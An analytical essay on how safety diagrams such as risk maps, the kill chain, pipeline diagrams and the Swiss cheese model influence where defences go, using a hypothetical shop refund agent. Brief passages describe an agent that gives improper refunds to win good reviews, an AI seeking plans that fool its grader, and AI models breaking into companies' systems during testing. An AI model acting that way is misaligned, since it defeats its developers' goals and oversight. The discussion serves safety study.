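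In *The everyday life of risk management* (2014), Power reports from a workshop of researchers that risk maps can strengthen different groups' commitment to a project, but can also distract people and turn risk management into a compliance exercise. A map's effect depends largely on the other people, ideas and tools involved.

### Risk maps in a Norwegian oil project

Accounting researchers have studied risk maps, also called risk matrices, more closely than any other kind of safety diagram. In *Performing risk and the project*, Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer (2013) studied a case in the Norwegian oil industry, where separate companies had to cooperate on a project. They treat the maps as "mediating instruments", tools that connect people whose aims differ.

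Silvia Jordan's history of risk maps in *Risk&Regulation* helps explain why the format suits a joint project. Statisticians were multiplying probability by impact in the seventeenth century, but the first risk grids appeared only in the 1980s. The grids drew more on the "decision matrices" that business strategists used to compare options than on the mathematics of insurance. Their promoters argued that careful probability calculations took too long and cost too much for everyday use, and that a complete list of risks mattered more than a precise one.

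From the mid-1990s, the maps also had traffic-light colours. An engineer, an accountant and a manager at a partner company can all see that red is bad without studying a number. The grid also puts very different dangers, such as an injury, a budget overrun and a bad headline, on the same two axes, so people can rank them against each other. Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018), in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices*, argue that the maps' appeal comes mainly from this symbolism, and much less from precise measurement, because the symbolism makes complicated and perhaps poorly understood processes look simple and manageable.

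People use the map to forecast trouble, but they also read its colours as a grade for the project. Jordan observes that a project with nothing in the red area seems to be "on track". A project manager who wants to get rid of a red mark can pay for a defence, argue for a lower estimate, or ask to move the border between amber and red. Moving the border can be legitimate, because its position depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and textbooks and guidelines often encourage companies to adjust it. But the finished map doesn't show whether a risk turned amber because of a new valve or a new border.

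Jordan says practitioners use risk maps to report efficiently, to move projects ahead by creating "reassurance and commitment among distributed actors", and to set agendas by presenting their concerns as risks. She adds that these uses go well beyond the maps' official purpose of spotting early warnings and imagining how things could turn out differently.

A map can gain authority because it keeps partners working together, whether or not the risks on it are in the right places. It is most likely to lead to a defence by setting the agenda for meetings. An engineer who gets a worry onto the map gets time to discuss it, which may lead to funding. But partners also value the map because it reassures them, and this can work against the engineer, since a new red mark threatens their confidence. Jordan describes how people use the maps but does not count how many defences moved as a result.

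### When the decision comes first

The decision may often come before the drawing, although all of the above assumes the opposite. The shop may have bought its email filter in March because a vendor had one on sale, and the security manager may not have drawn it as the first slice of a layered diagram until April.

Starbuck (1983) argues in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations mostly act without reflection, then create problems, threats and opportunities to justify what they have done. On that account, a company's threat list is a by-product of what it was already doing.

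The best-known example is the disaster plans that Lee Clarke calls "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). These plans persuade people that a danger is under control when nobody has the knowledge or experience to control it. In his examples, oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons of oil from the open sea, and officials planned to evacuate crowded Long Island after a nuclear accident.

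The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that set out lines of command, replacements for staff who died and the available means of transport, as Guillén (2001) recounts in a review of the book. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. The plan described the organisation in detail but left out the collapse of the society that relied on the mail.

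Clarke also explains that the content of such plans comes from more familiar emergencies. An electricity company deals with storms and floods all the time but has almost no experience of a reactor accident, so it adapts its storm plan. Like Latour's immutable mobiles, the plan keeps its form in a new setting, but it doesn't fit this one. An evacuation after a meltdown depends on things that an ordinary storm may never test, such as whether emergency workers would stay at their posts or go home to look after their families.

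The decision to build or run the dangerous system usually comes first in these cases, and the plan helps to defend it. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, describe organisations using plans to justify ever more complex systems to themselves and to outsiders. According to Guillén, Clarke treats fantasy documents as the outcome of conflict among companies, regulators, courts, local governments, protest groups and the press, so the plans are not simply deceit. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

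Guillén's one serious complaint is that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make things worse. In some passages, Clarke says the organisation carries on exactly as it would have without the plan. Towards the end of the book, Clarke says people who believe in the plan become less watchful, learn less and neglect prevention. Guillén suspects the second view is right but says Clarke needed to support it better.

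A diagram drawn to justify one decision can shape the next, which makes the dispute over whether diagrams or decisions come first less sharp. Suppose an organisation buys an email filter in March and draws a diagram in April to justify the purchase. The diagram is still on file when the next budget round begins. If it leads the board to believe that the filter has dealt with hostile email, the board may refuse money for tighter limits on the payment tool.

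### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Comparing dates can help show whether diagrams influence spending decisions or follow them. If they influence decisions, a new box should appear on the diagram before anyone spends money on it. If they follow, the purchase order should be older than the box. Document histories and budget drafts often record both dates. But a diagram can predate an order without having caused the decision to buy. A manager may decide on a purchase, draw the diagram to persuade her colleagues and only then place the order.

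Changes imposed from outside are more informative. Suppose a parent company imposes a new diagram template on half of its subsidiaries this year and on the rest next year, for reasons unrelated to their safety problems. If the diagram influences where defences go, the first group should shift spending this year towards what the new boxes represent, while the second group's spending stays the same. If it doesn't, staff in the first group will relabel their existing defences and keep buying the same things.

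Mistakes in a diagram are useful for the same reason. The security manager left the memory off her sketch because she ran out of room, so the omission had nothing to do with cost or danger. If the memory is still unprotected a year later and the minutes contain no discussion of it, the sketch is probably part of the reason. If the minutes show that engineers considered the memory and chose to spend the money elsewhere, the sketch probably had little to do with it.

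A drill can reveal that a plan is a fantasy document, one that may reassure the public but does not guide action. Researchers can watch whether staff consult the plan, whether they can follow its instructions, and whether anyone's routine changes afterwards.

Vine can put the phases of reporting at Heathrow Terminal 2 in order, which is more than most studies of safety diagrams offer. But the client changed the incentives, measures and meetings together, so nobody can tell how much difference a new dashboard would have made by itself.

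### Whether safety pictures make anyone safer

Even if a diagram does influence where practitioners put defences, it may lead them to better or worse choices. Le Coze and Reiman asked the contributors to their 2023 volume for examples of successful safety pictures, and found that "successful" could mean that a picture had spread widely or that it had made people safer. Some pictures, including the Swiss cheese model, have spread widely among researchers and practitioners, but Le Coze and Reiman found too little empirical research to draw conclusions about their effect on safety.

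Posters are among the most common safety pictures in the world, and the ideas behind them have changed a great deal over the decades, but there is little research on whether they have become better at preventing accidents. The same is true of the models and methods that safety staff use. Practitioners adopt methods more for ease of use than for scientific quality, so a method's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

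The volume includes case studies of a design project and of the construction of an underground railway. Pictures clearly mattered to people's daily work in both, but neither study can show whether the pictures reduced accidents. Le Coze and Reiman suggest asking instead which lines of reasoning a picture supports and what it makes less prominent. Researchers can study that by watching people argue over a drawing for an afternoon, whereas they might wait many years for enough accidents to compare two drawings.

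## Pipeline diagrams and defences placed by stage

The easiest way to plan defences from a pipeline diagram is to add a check at each stage and make whoever runs that stage responsible for it. A manager can assign all the checks in one meeting.

Practitioners usually put a gate at the last arrow before release. The online shop's refund agent, for example, must pass a set of tests before customers can write to it. Stopping a launch costs less than recalling an agent that has already paid out money. But practitioners who rely on a gate assume that a model can do no harm until it is through, and that assumption failed in 2026, when AI models broke into real companies' systems while developers were testing the models. They also assume that customers will deal with the same agent that passed the tests, which stops being true when the shop connects a new tool or rewrites its refund rules.

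Dangers that cross boxes are harder to assign. Suppose a dishonest customer gets a false claim past the agent, the shop files the refund as approved, and a year later the training team uses approved refunds to train a new version. Customer service saw one doubtful refund and the training team sees thousands of approved ones, so neither has much reason to look for a pattern. Nobody at the shop has the job of finding dangers outside every box, such as a guide for sale on how to trick the agent.

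### The kill chain

Computer security has a well-known stage diagram, drawn to decide where defences should go. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) divided the attacker's work, rather than the defender's, into stages. All three worked for the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and were worried about well-funded attackers who return repeatedly to steal military or commercial secrets, and who get past antivirus software and routine updates.

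They took the name "kill chain" from the US military, whose own version runs from finding a target to assessing the damage. It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. An intruder depends on every step too, so a defender has to break only one of these seven:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
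2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides malicious code in an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the victim by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually because of a flaw in the victim's software.
5. Installation: the code adds a back door that lets the attacker return.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker starts giving it orders.
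7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, which is usually to copy data.

Hutchins and colleagues then cross these phases with six kinds of action from American military doctrine. This is their example grid, with some of the technical terms spelled out:

| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | – | – | – | – |
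| Weaponisation | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | – | – |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Software patch | Data execution prevention | – | – | – |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Restricted file area | Antivirus | – | – | – |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit (a deliberately slow connection) | Redirected web address | – |
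| Actions on objectives | Audit log | – | – | Traffic limits | Honeypot (a decoy system) | – |

### How an empty cell becomes a purchase

Of the 42 cells, 20 are empty. A security team that copies the grid and fills in its own tools will also have blanks. Hutchins and colleagues say that defenders should "plan investment roadmaps to rectify any capability gaps". They equate completeness with resilience, and say that the model prioritises investment. A team thatיfollows this advice will treat a blank in the "deceive" column as a gap, add it to the roadmap and request money to fill it, which makes it easy for a vendor to sell a product that fits the cell.

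The grid doesn't show how much a blank cell matters. A private company generally has no legal right to destroy a foreign attacker's server, so it may be right to leave the last column empty permanently. Another cell may be blank because the defence next to it already works well. All the cells are the same size on the page, and the research on partition dependence suggests that people will treat them as closer in importance than they are.

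Although breaking one link is enough to stop an attack, defenders want many defences because persistent attackers change their methods, as a case from Lockheed Martin shows. On 3 March 2009, the company's response team caught an email sent to five people with an infected PDF about an aerospace conference attached. The PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. A similar email came from the same address the next day. On 23 March, a third email came from a new sender, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft.

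No patch existed for that flaw, and Microsoft did not release one until May. But the attacker had sent the third email through the same internet address as the second and had reused the back door from both earlier attempts. The team recognised the overlap and blocked the email.

This is a company's account of its own success, with no comparison to a team that worked without the diagram. Still, it describes a plausible way for a stage diagram to help. After blocking an email at delivery, the analysts worked out what would have happened in every later phase and used what they learned against the next attempt. People often miss links between boxes on a pipeline diagram, but this team had a rule to trace each attack through every box.

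The idea spread quickly. By July 2012, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, was recommending defences for each phase (MITRE, 2012). (It later published ATT&CK, a much longer list of attackers' techniques.) Neither document records what any organisation bought as a result.

### Early phases and outside attackers

Critics often complain that the kill chain favours defences against the early phases and against outsiders. The original paper partly supports this complaint. Hutchins and colleagues call it "essential" to move defences to earlier phases, and six of their seven phases come before the attacker acts on their objectives.

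Their grid, however, has 8 entries for the three phases before the malicious code runs and 11 for the three phases after it runs. Command and control has the most entries of any phase. A company that bought everything in the grid would have more late defences than early ones, whereas following the text would mean trying to shift effort to earlier phases.

The preference for early phases was also a deliberate choice rather than an unnoticed effect of the diagram, though the reasons for it can be disputed. Response teams at the time usually started work after a break-in, when the attacker already had a foothold. An early block also protects a laptop after it leaves the company's network, when the defenders can no longer watch it.

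The focus on outsiders is a bigger problem. The paper defines an intruder as someone who must "breach a trusted boundary" and establish a presence inside it. A dishonest accounts clerk is already inside and has a password, so can skip the first six phases. Only the three entries in the bottom row still apply. Hutchins and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had drawn separate phases for insiders, so a stage diagram can cover a dishonest clerk if its designer chooses the stages with insiders in mind.

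The refund agent resembles the clerk because it has a login and a payment tool from its first day. An attack by email can go through delivery, exploitation and the final action in a single reply without installing anything, so defenders have very little time to act between phases. An agent that grants improper refunds to collect good reviews starts in the bottom row without an attacker.

### What practitioners drew

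The kill chain gives practitioners a ready-made picture. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examines the pictures practitioners already had. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models trained on examples.

The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, in fields that included healthcare, recruitment and computer security. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Each participant described a project, sketched its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and discussed possible threats and defences. The researchers then described several attacks and asked the participants to add any relevant ones in a different colour:

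- Evasion: changing an input slightly so that the model misreads it.
- Poisoning: corrupting the data that the model learns from.
- Membership inference: working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

The study came out a few months before ChatGPT, so it describes teams that built systems such as image classifiers. People who build agents today may draw quite different diagrams.

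Eleven of the 15 presented their project in chronological order or as some kind of flow. Twelve included parts that the researchers had not expected, such as databases and equipment for capturing data. Six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines in one project, and five showed the pipeline as part of a larger product.

Participants mostly marked threats at the model, its input or the environment in which it ran. One drew an attack as three arrows passing through several components, while another marked no threats. Participants marked few defences, and often attached them to a single component, such as the data or the model. One participant, who worked in video surveillance, instead protected a connection between components by letting data leave the cameras' network but blocking anything coming in from the internet.

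This fits the idea that people give each box a check. But the researchers asked participants for the pipeline first and the threats afterwards, which may have encouraged them to place threats and defences on boxes. The researchers also studied only what people said and drew, and did not look at budgets.

Academic papers on these attacks usually studied one model in isolation, but the practitioners saw the model as one part of a workflow. Bieringer and colleagues consider this one of their two main findings. The wider view is useful because an attacker can also reach a model through a database, a stolen password or the interface that customers use.

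A practitioner's mental model can also mislead. One participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues thought that someone who wanted to poison a model would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, but an attacker might only need to upload bad data like any other user. The participant seems to have pictured an attacker who breaks in, as in the kill chain. The study's other main finding was that participants often mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary computer security in this way.

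Four of the 15 participants also said that attacks on machine learning were somebody else's responsibility, and one called them a "concern of the other teams". The drawings may not explain this, because seven participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks. A person who thinks a threat is far-fetched has little reason to ask who is responsible for it. But another participant reported that ordinary criminals were already exploiting gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud.

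Some participants ran useful defences without recognising them as defences. Three had humans checking the model's work for reasons unrelated to security. A team that thinks of these checks only as quality control could cut them to save money without noticing that it has also weakened its security. Another participant drew an arrow from the end of the pipeline back to the raw data, because the team used uncertain results to train the next version. This improved the model, but an attacker might be able to poison the data by the same route.

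### Outer and inner alignment

Stage diagrams can divide up research as well as defences. One example is research on alignment, which means getting an AI model to pursue what its developers intend. *Inner and Outer Alignment*, an online survey, credits the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, with splitting the alignment problem in two. The split follows a short pipeline from what the developers want, to the objective they use in training, to the resulting model.

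Outer alignment, at the first arrow, concerns whether the training objective captures what the developers want. If the refund agent earns a high score in training for every positive review, it may learn to give money away. Inner alignment, at the second arrow, concerns whether the model adopts the objective as its own goal. Even if the score rewards only refunds that follow the shop's rules, the agent might learn to pay anyone who is polite if all the valid claims in training happened to be politely written.

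Each half attracted its own research. Researchers working on the outer half look for better ways to score a model's behaviour, such as by training a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Those working on the inner half test whether a model still pursues the intended goal in unfamiliar situations, and look inside the model for signs of a different goal. Some methods serve both halves. For example, a tool that reveals a model's goal would help whether the objective was bad or the model failed to learn a good one.

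In his 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this split leads people to seek solutions they don't need. He criticises a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want almost perfectly, train a model on it, and get the model to care about nothing else.

Turner first criticizes the objective, using the example of an AI that should make diamonds. If its objective is a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, rather than the number of diamonds it makes, the AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The developers then need a grader that a very capable AI cannot fool. Turner thinks building one may be harder than the whole alignment problem, and says he is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that trick it.

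He also denies that the training objective has to resemble the goal. Training changes a model's internal workings bit by bit, and he compares the objective to a chisel, which doesn't need to look like the statue. The shop's developers could reward the agent for habits such as looking up an order before replying, without writing a formula for fair treatment of customers. Finally, he doubts that a model must adopt its training objective exactly. He cites humans, who he thinks acquired their values without adopting any such objective.

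If Turner is right, the diagram led researchers to pay less attention to the possibility that an imperfect objective could produce a good model. Because it has a box for the objective between the developers' wishes and the model, they tried to perfect the objective and then copy it into the model. Turner himself had found the split appealing and easy to agree with, but he tried and failed to imagine a real situation in which both halves were solved.

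That is one researcher's account of his own thinking, and it doesn't show that the split misdirected the field. Turner points out that nobody has managed to write a safe objective even for a task as small as copying a strawberry. He admits that this may be because alignment is hard or because the split is a poor way to approach it. He also says the split has some uses. It gives people two questions to ask about any training plan, and the refund agent could fail either.

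The essay quotes another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who says you can't generally look at a system and tell which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms to describe a two-step plan. Trouble is more likely when people treat those steps as separate parts of every AI system, each with its own specialists.

### Counting research and proposed defences

If stage diagrams guide where practitioners put their effort, some stages should receive much more of it than others. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for such a pattern in 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability.

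The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release. Of all generative AI papers, including those not about safety, only 4% of the companies' and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

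The count depends partly on how Strauss and colleagues defined their categories. An AI model read each safety paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of eight categories. One was called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counted as work on the period before release. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, ended up there even though users encounter the flattery after release. The researchers noticed this and counted papers on sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour separately, but found only six from companies and 16 from universities.

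Strauss and colleagues suggest three causes, and diagrams are not among them. The first is commercial incentives, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may invite lawsuits. The second is that companies hold the records of how people use their models, so outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. The third is a philosophy concerned with human extinction, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. This philosophy is a mental model, and it would lead people to work on the AI model before release even without a pipeline diagram. But Strauss and colleagues infer these causes and do not test them against each other.

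Published papers are also a poor measure of defences. A company might employ a hundred people to watch for fraud and publish nothing about their methods.

Another approach is to count the defences that people recommend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database released in 2026, contains 2,206 recommended measures from 47 frameworks. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts to suggest others. An AI model then labelled each measure by AI lifecycle stage, responsible actor and other attributes, and the team checked its labels against those of human reviewers.

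Having both labels is useful because a stage can have many recommended defences but nobody to carry them out. A reader can, for example, filter the database for deployment measures and see whether they fall to the model's developer or to a business like the shop. But the database covers proposed measures, and the MIT team warns that it does not show which ones organisations use or how well they work. The team also left out documents about a single type of AI system, so a list written only for agents, such as the OWASP list, would not qualify.

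An earlier version shows how strongly the lifecycle shapes these recommendations, or at least how well they fit into it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and considered several ways to sort them, including by lifecycle stage, by actor and by the risk addressed. Categories based on the lifecycle and on the social and technical structure around AI fit the most measures. The final version of these categories held 815 of the 831.

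This could mean that the frameworks' writers had lifecycle diagrams in mind. It could also be because nearly every measure has to happen at some time, so a set of stages can hold almost anything. The researchers had also adjusted their categories to fit leftover measures, which makes a high score less surprising. The 2026 database classifies measures mainly by what they aim to achieve and how they bring about change, with lifecycle stage as an additional label.

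Laws and policies seem to emphasise different stages from company research. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a joint project between the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and the MIT team. They mapped more than 1,000 governance documents, partly by lifecycle stage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that current governance tends to favour "downstream controls over early-stage intervention", and recommends more attention to the stage when developers collect and process data.

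Companies and governments use similar lifecycle diagrams but focus on different stages, so the diagrams alone are unlikely to determine where they put their effort. A simpler explanation is that each works on the stages it can reach. Developers control training, while a government usually deals with an AI system only once it is on the market. The comparison is rough, because one count covers research papers and the other covers laws and policies, and they divide the lifecycle differently.

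### When the diagram is not the cause

Research on fairness in machine learning offers the most detailed count by stage and some clues about causes. Black, Naidu and colleagues collected about 1,000 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, for *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). About 300 dealt with unfairness that arises from a choice at a particular stage, such as the choice of data.

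Most of the effort went into statistical modelling, the stage at which developers choose a type of model and the formula it optimises. Few papers examined whether anyone should build the system at all, or whether it predicts the right thing. What a system predicts can matter a great deal. One American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were, which added to racial disparities in who received extra help. Changes at the modelling stage would not have made cost a good measure of illness.

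Few papers examined how stages affect each other. One found that a technique for correcting an unrepresentative sample can make a model less fair if the labels are also biased. A team that assigns one fix to each box in its diagram could therefore install two sensible fixes and get a worse result.

Black and colleagues suspect that researchers neglect some stages because those stages offer less chance of a novel mathematical result. This explanation, which does not involve diagrams, is a guess but a reasonable one. Academics need publications, and a new formula is easier to publish than an account of why a hospital should not have bought a system.

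The law can also push a defence towards one stage. In 2020, the lending company Upstart agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in its model. The investigators found a relevant difference between Black and white applicants and looked for a fairer model that predicted almost as well. They rejected the standard fairness techniques, apparently because these use race in ways that could break anti-discrimination law. Instead, they tried different combinations of the applicant information that the model used.

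The investigators found a less discriminatory version of Upstart's model, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated the model before they finished. Black and colleagues think that a search across the whole pipeline might have been faster. The investigators' report gives legal reasons for their focus on one stage, though someone who saw only the result might have blamed a narrow picture of the system.

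Black and colleagues also describe a classroom exercise in which 37 students received a pipeline diagram to use. The students, who had all taken a course in machine learning, heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, with examples of how choices at each stage can cause harm. They then had half an hour to discuss a system in small groups, find possible causes of harm and suggest remedies.

The groups struggled with the exercise. Several blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. A group that studied child welfare suggested that a system harmed Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, but that could not plausibly have caused the harm. The exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the diagram helped a little or not at all. It does suggest that a complete pipeline diagram is not enough to lead people to a good defence if they don't understand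 how each stage produces harm.

Black and colleagues responded with "pipeline cards", which are lists of questions for each stage, such as whether missing data affects some groups more than others. The last part of the card is a question about any other decisions the team made outside the named stages. It resembles the "all other problems" branch of the car fault tree, to which people gave far too little weight, although the team at least has to answer a written question. Black and colleagues were still testing the cards when they published them.

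## Layered-defence diagrams and the assumption of independence

Staff who plan from a pipeline diagram tend to put one check at each stage, whereas a layered defence has several checks against the same danger. The extra checks help a great deal unless they fail together, in which case they help very little. The Swiss cheese model doesn't show whether checks are likely to fail together, although some of its early versions came closer to showing this.

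### From a paper napkin to slices of cheese

In the early 1970s, the British psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He started collecting everyday mistakes like this. In the 1980s, after disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he turned to studying the organisations in which people make mistakes, as Larouzée and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020).

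Reason compared the hidden weaknesses of an organisation to an illness that develops for years before anyone notices it. A manager who cuts the maintenance budget may cause no accident that year, but the worn equipment can later combine with somebody's slip to cause one. Reason called the hidden weakness a latent error and the slip an active error. He wanted safety staff to concentrate on latent errors, because they can find these before an accident happens.

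The drawing began in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added the holes. Wreathall brought the idea of layered defence from the nuclear industry, but in the version that Reason published in 1990, only the last of the five parts was defences. The first four showed where trouble comes from: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as equipment and trained staff, and the work itself.

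Reason kept changing the diagram. By 1993 he had added an arrow that ran directly from management's decisions to the defences, because he had concluded from accident reports that a bad decision can weaken defences even if nobody on the front line makes a mistake. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom and had two-way arrows for feedback, but Reason soon dropped it. In 1997 he put the causes of weak defences in a triangle at right angles to the path of the accident.

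In 2000 he wrote an article for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power did. He simplified the drawing with an idea from Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator. Each defence became a slice of Swiss cheese and each weakness a hole, and an arrow passed through the holes to the accident. Most people know this version. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes it as a simplification that drops the causal pathways.

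The pathways in the 1993 drawing were useful to anyone deciding where to put a defence, because they showed that one management decision, such as ending maintenance of all alarms, might weaken several defences at once. In the 2000 drawing, the slices stand apart and nothing connects them.

The text that went with the drawing was more careful. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote that the holes keep opening, unlike those in real cheese. In his 1997 book he had said that a moving picture would suit the idea best, with whole layers coming and going as staff switch off defences for tests or maintenance. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, point out that nobody could work out this movement from the printed drawing. They also note that the slices all have the same size and shape, which may suggest that all defences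 are equally strong. They add that researchers have hardly studied what people see in the picture, so this effect on readers remains a guess.

### Too simple, or simple enough to use

As the drawing spread in the 2000s, other safety researchers began to criticise it. Erik Hollnagel classed it as "complex linear", because the accident still travels in a straight line even though it has several causes. He thought people who see accidents this way respond by strengthening defences. Sidney Dekker worried that such people would check each part of a system separately and neglect how the parts work together.

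Bracco and Ivaldi explain that an accident can happen without any hole, because things that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent doesn't ask customers to return goods worth less than £20, and lets them claim for each item in an order separately. Both rules are sensible, but a customer who orders 30 cheap items can claim for all of them and keep the goods. Someone who inspects each rule for holes will find none.

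Others complained that the drawing is vague. A hole could be a bad decision, a broken alarm or a tired nurse, and users get no method for matching the slices and holes to a real organisation. Some investigators also applied it too eagerly. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for distant causes may have gone too far, and later critics described investigations that looked for managers to blame when an ordinary mistake had been the main cause.

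Nancy Leveson, an engineer who prefers to draw a system as a structure of controls, made the criticism that matters most for layered defence. She called the Swiss cheese model a new version of the domino model from the 1930s, which shows an accident as the last in a row of falling dominoes. She also observed that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent.

Larouzée and Le Coze defend the model, saying its critics attack only the 2000 drawing and ignore the earlier ones, which had feedback and included senior managers. They credit the model with helping to shift investigators' attention from individuals to whole organisations. Reason never meant it as a theory that an experiment could refute, and cared more about whether people found it useful. Larouzée and Le Coze also mention that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company with clients such as British Airways, and that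 a rival who replaces a popular model may gain clients too.

Much of this is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has only the 2000 drawing. The critics' motives also have no bearing on whether barriers are independent. Larouzée and Le Coze quote Leveson's remark about independence but reply to a different part of the passage, about where the operator's mistake appears in the drawing.

The argument continues in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, which classes both the domino and Swiss cheese models as chains of events. It warns that incident analysts can underestimate how much the model behind their method affects what they find.

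### How health professionals read the drawing

Thomas Perneger, of the University Hospitals of Geneva, tested whether people agree on what the drawing means. In late 2004 and early 2005 he gave a quiz to people at a conference on health care quality and to visitors to related websites. The quiz showed the 2000 drawing with its labels hidden, and people could tick several answers to each question. Perneger analysed the answers of the 85 people, from 31 countries, who said they knew the model quite well or very well.

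Most respondents understood the basic idea of Reason's Swiss cheese model. 72% said that a slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm, and 64% said that a hole is a weakness in the defences against error. But only 33% said that a hole could be a latent error and 20% that it could be an unsafe act, although Reason meant holes to include both. Fewer than half recognised the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's injury.

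On average, participants judged 15.3 of 23 statements correctly, when guessing would have given 11.5. Those who claimed to know the model very well did no better than those who knew it quite well. Perneger decided which answers were correct and the participants were volunteers, so the results may not hold for health professionals in general. Still, colleagues who talk about "slices" in a meeting could easily mean different things.

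Only 17% of those who took the quiz thought that a slice could be a procedure that limits the consequences of an error. A team that thinks of slices only as prevention will look for defences that stop a bad refund, and may overlook an arrangement with the bank to recall the money afterwards. Bracco and Ivaldi suggest that the solid look of the slices makes people think of physical barriers. The quiz's wording may also have contributed, because another answer described a slice as a barrier that protects patients, and people can easily think of a barrier as something that works before the harm.

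Perneger also asked respondents how to make the health care system safer. Of these, 89% chose to plug a hole and only 32% chose to add a slice, which counts against the suspicion that the drawing makes people want ever more layers. However, people answering a quiz don't face salesmen or deadlines. At the shop, a vendor can offer a new filter that works by Friday, while repairing the old one may require an engineer who is busy until spring.

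### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the shop has three layers of defence, and each misses 10% of hostile emails. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same email is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Of 10,000 hostile emails, about ten would get through. Independence means that the second layer is no more likely to miss an email the first layer missed than to miss any other.

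The University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* teaches students that the holes "usually do not line up". But AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, explains that in health care the holes line up more often than they would if their positions were independent.

Its example is an operation on the wrong side of the body. A hurried technologist mislabels an X-ray, a hurried surgeon doesn't notice, and the team rushes when marking the correct place on the patient. Three defences were supposed to prevent the mistake, but the same hurry weakened all of them. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several defences at once.

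Engineers describe the problem with a number called the beta factor, written β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure. It is the probability that, when one layer fails, a common cause has taken out the others too. A simple estimate of the chance that every layer misses is:

βp + ((1−β)p)^n

Here p is the share of emails that each layer misses and n is the number of layers. The first term covers misses with a common cause, and the second covers emails that all the layers miss for separate reasons.

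If β is 0.1, a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats every layer. With three layers and a p of 0.1, the estimate is:

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)^3 = 0.01 + 0.000729 = 0.010729

That is about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that independence would give. The next table shows the share of hostile emails that get past different numbers of layers:

| Layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
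|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 0.50% |

With β at 0.1, the second layer is well worth adding, but the fourth helps little. The fourth layer lowers the share of hostile emails that gets through from 1.07% to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving β lowers it to 0.59%. In 10,000 hostile emails, the fourth layer stops about 7 more and halving β stops about 49 more. Adding layers can't bring the share below βp, which is 1% here.

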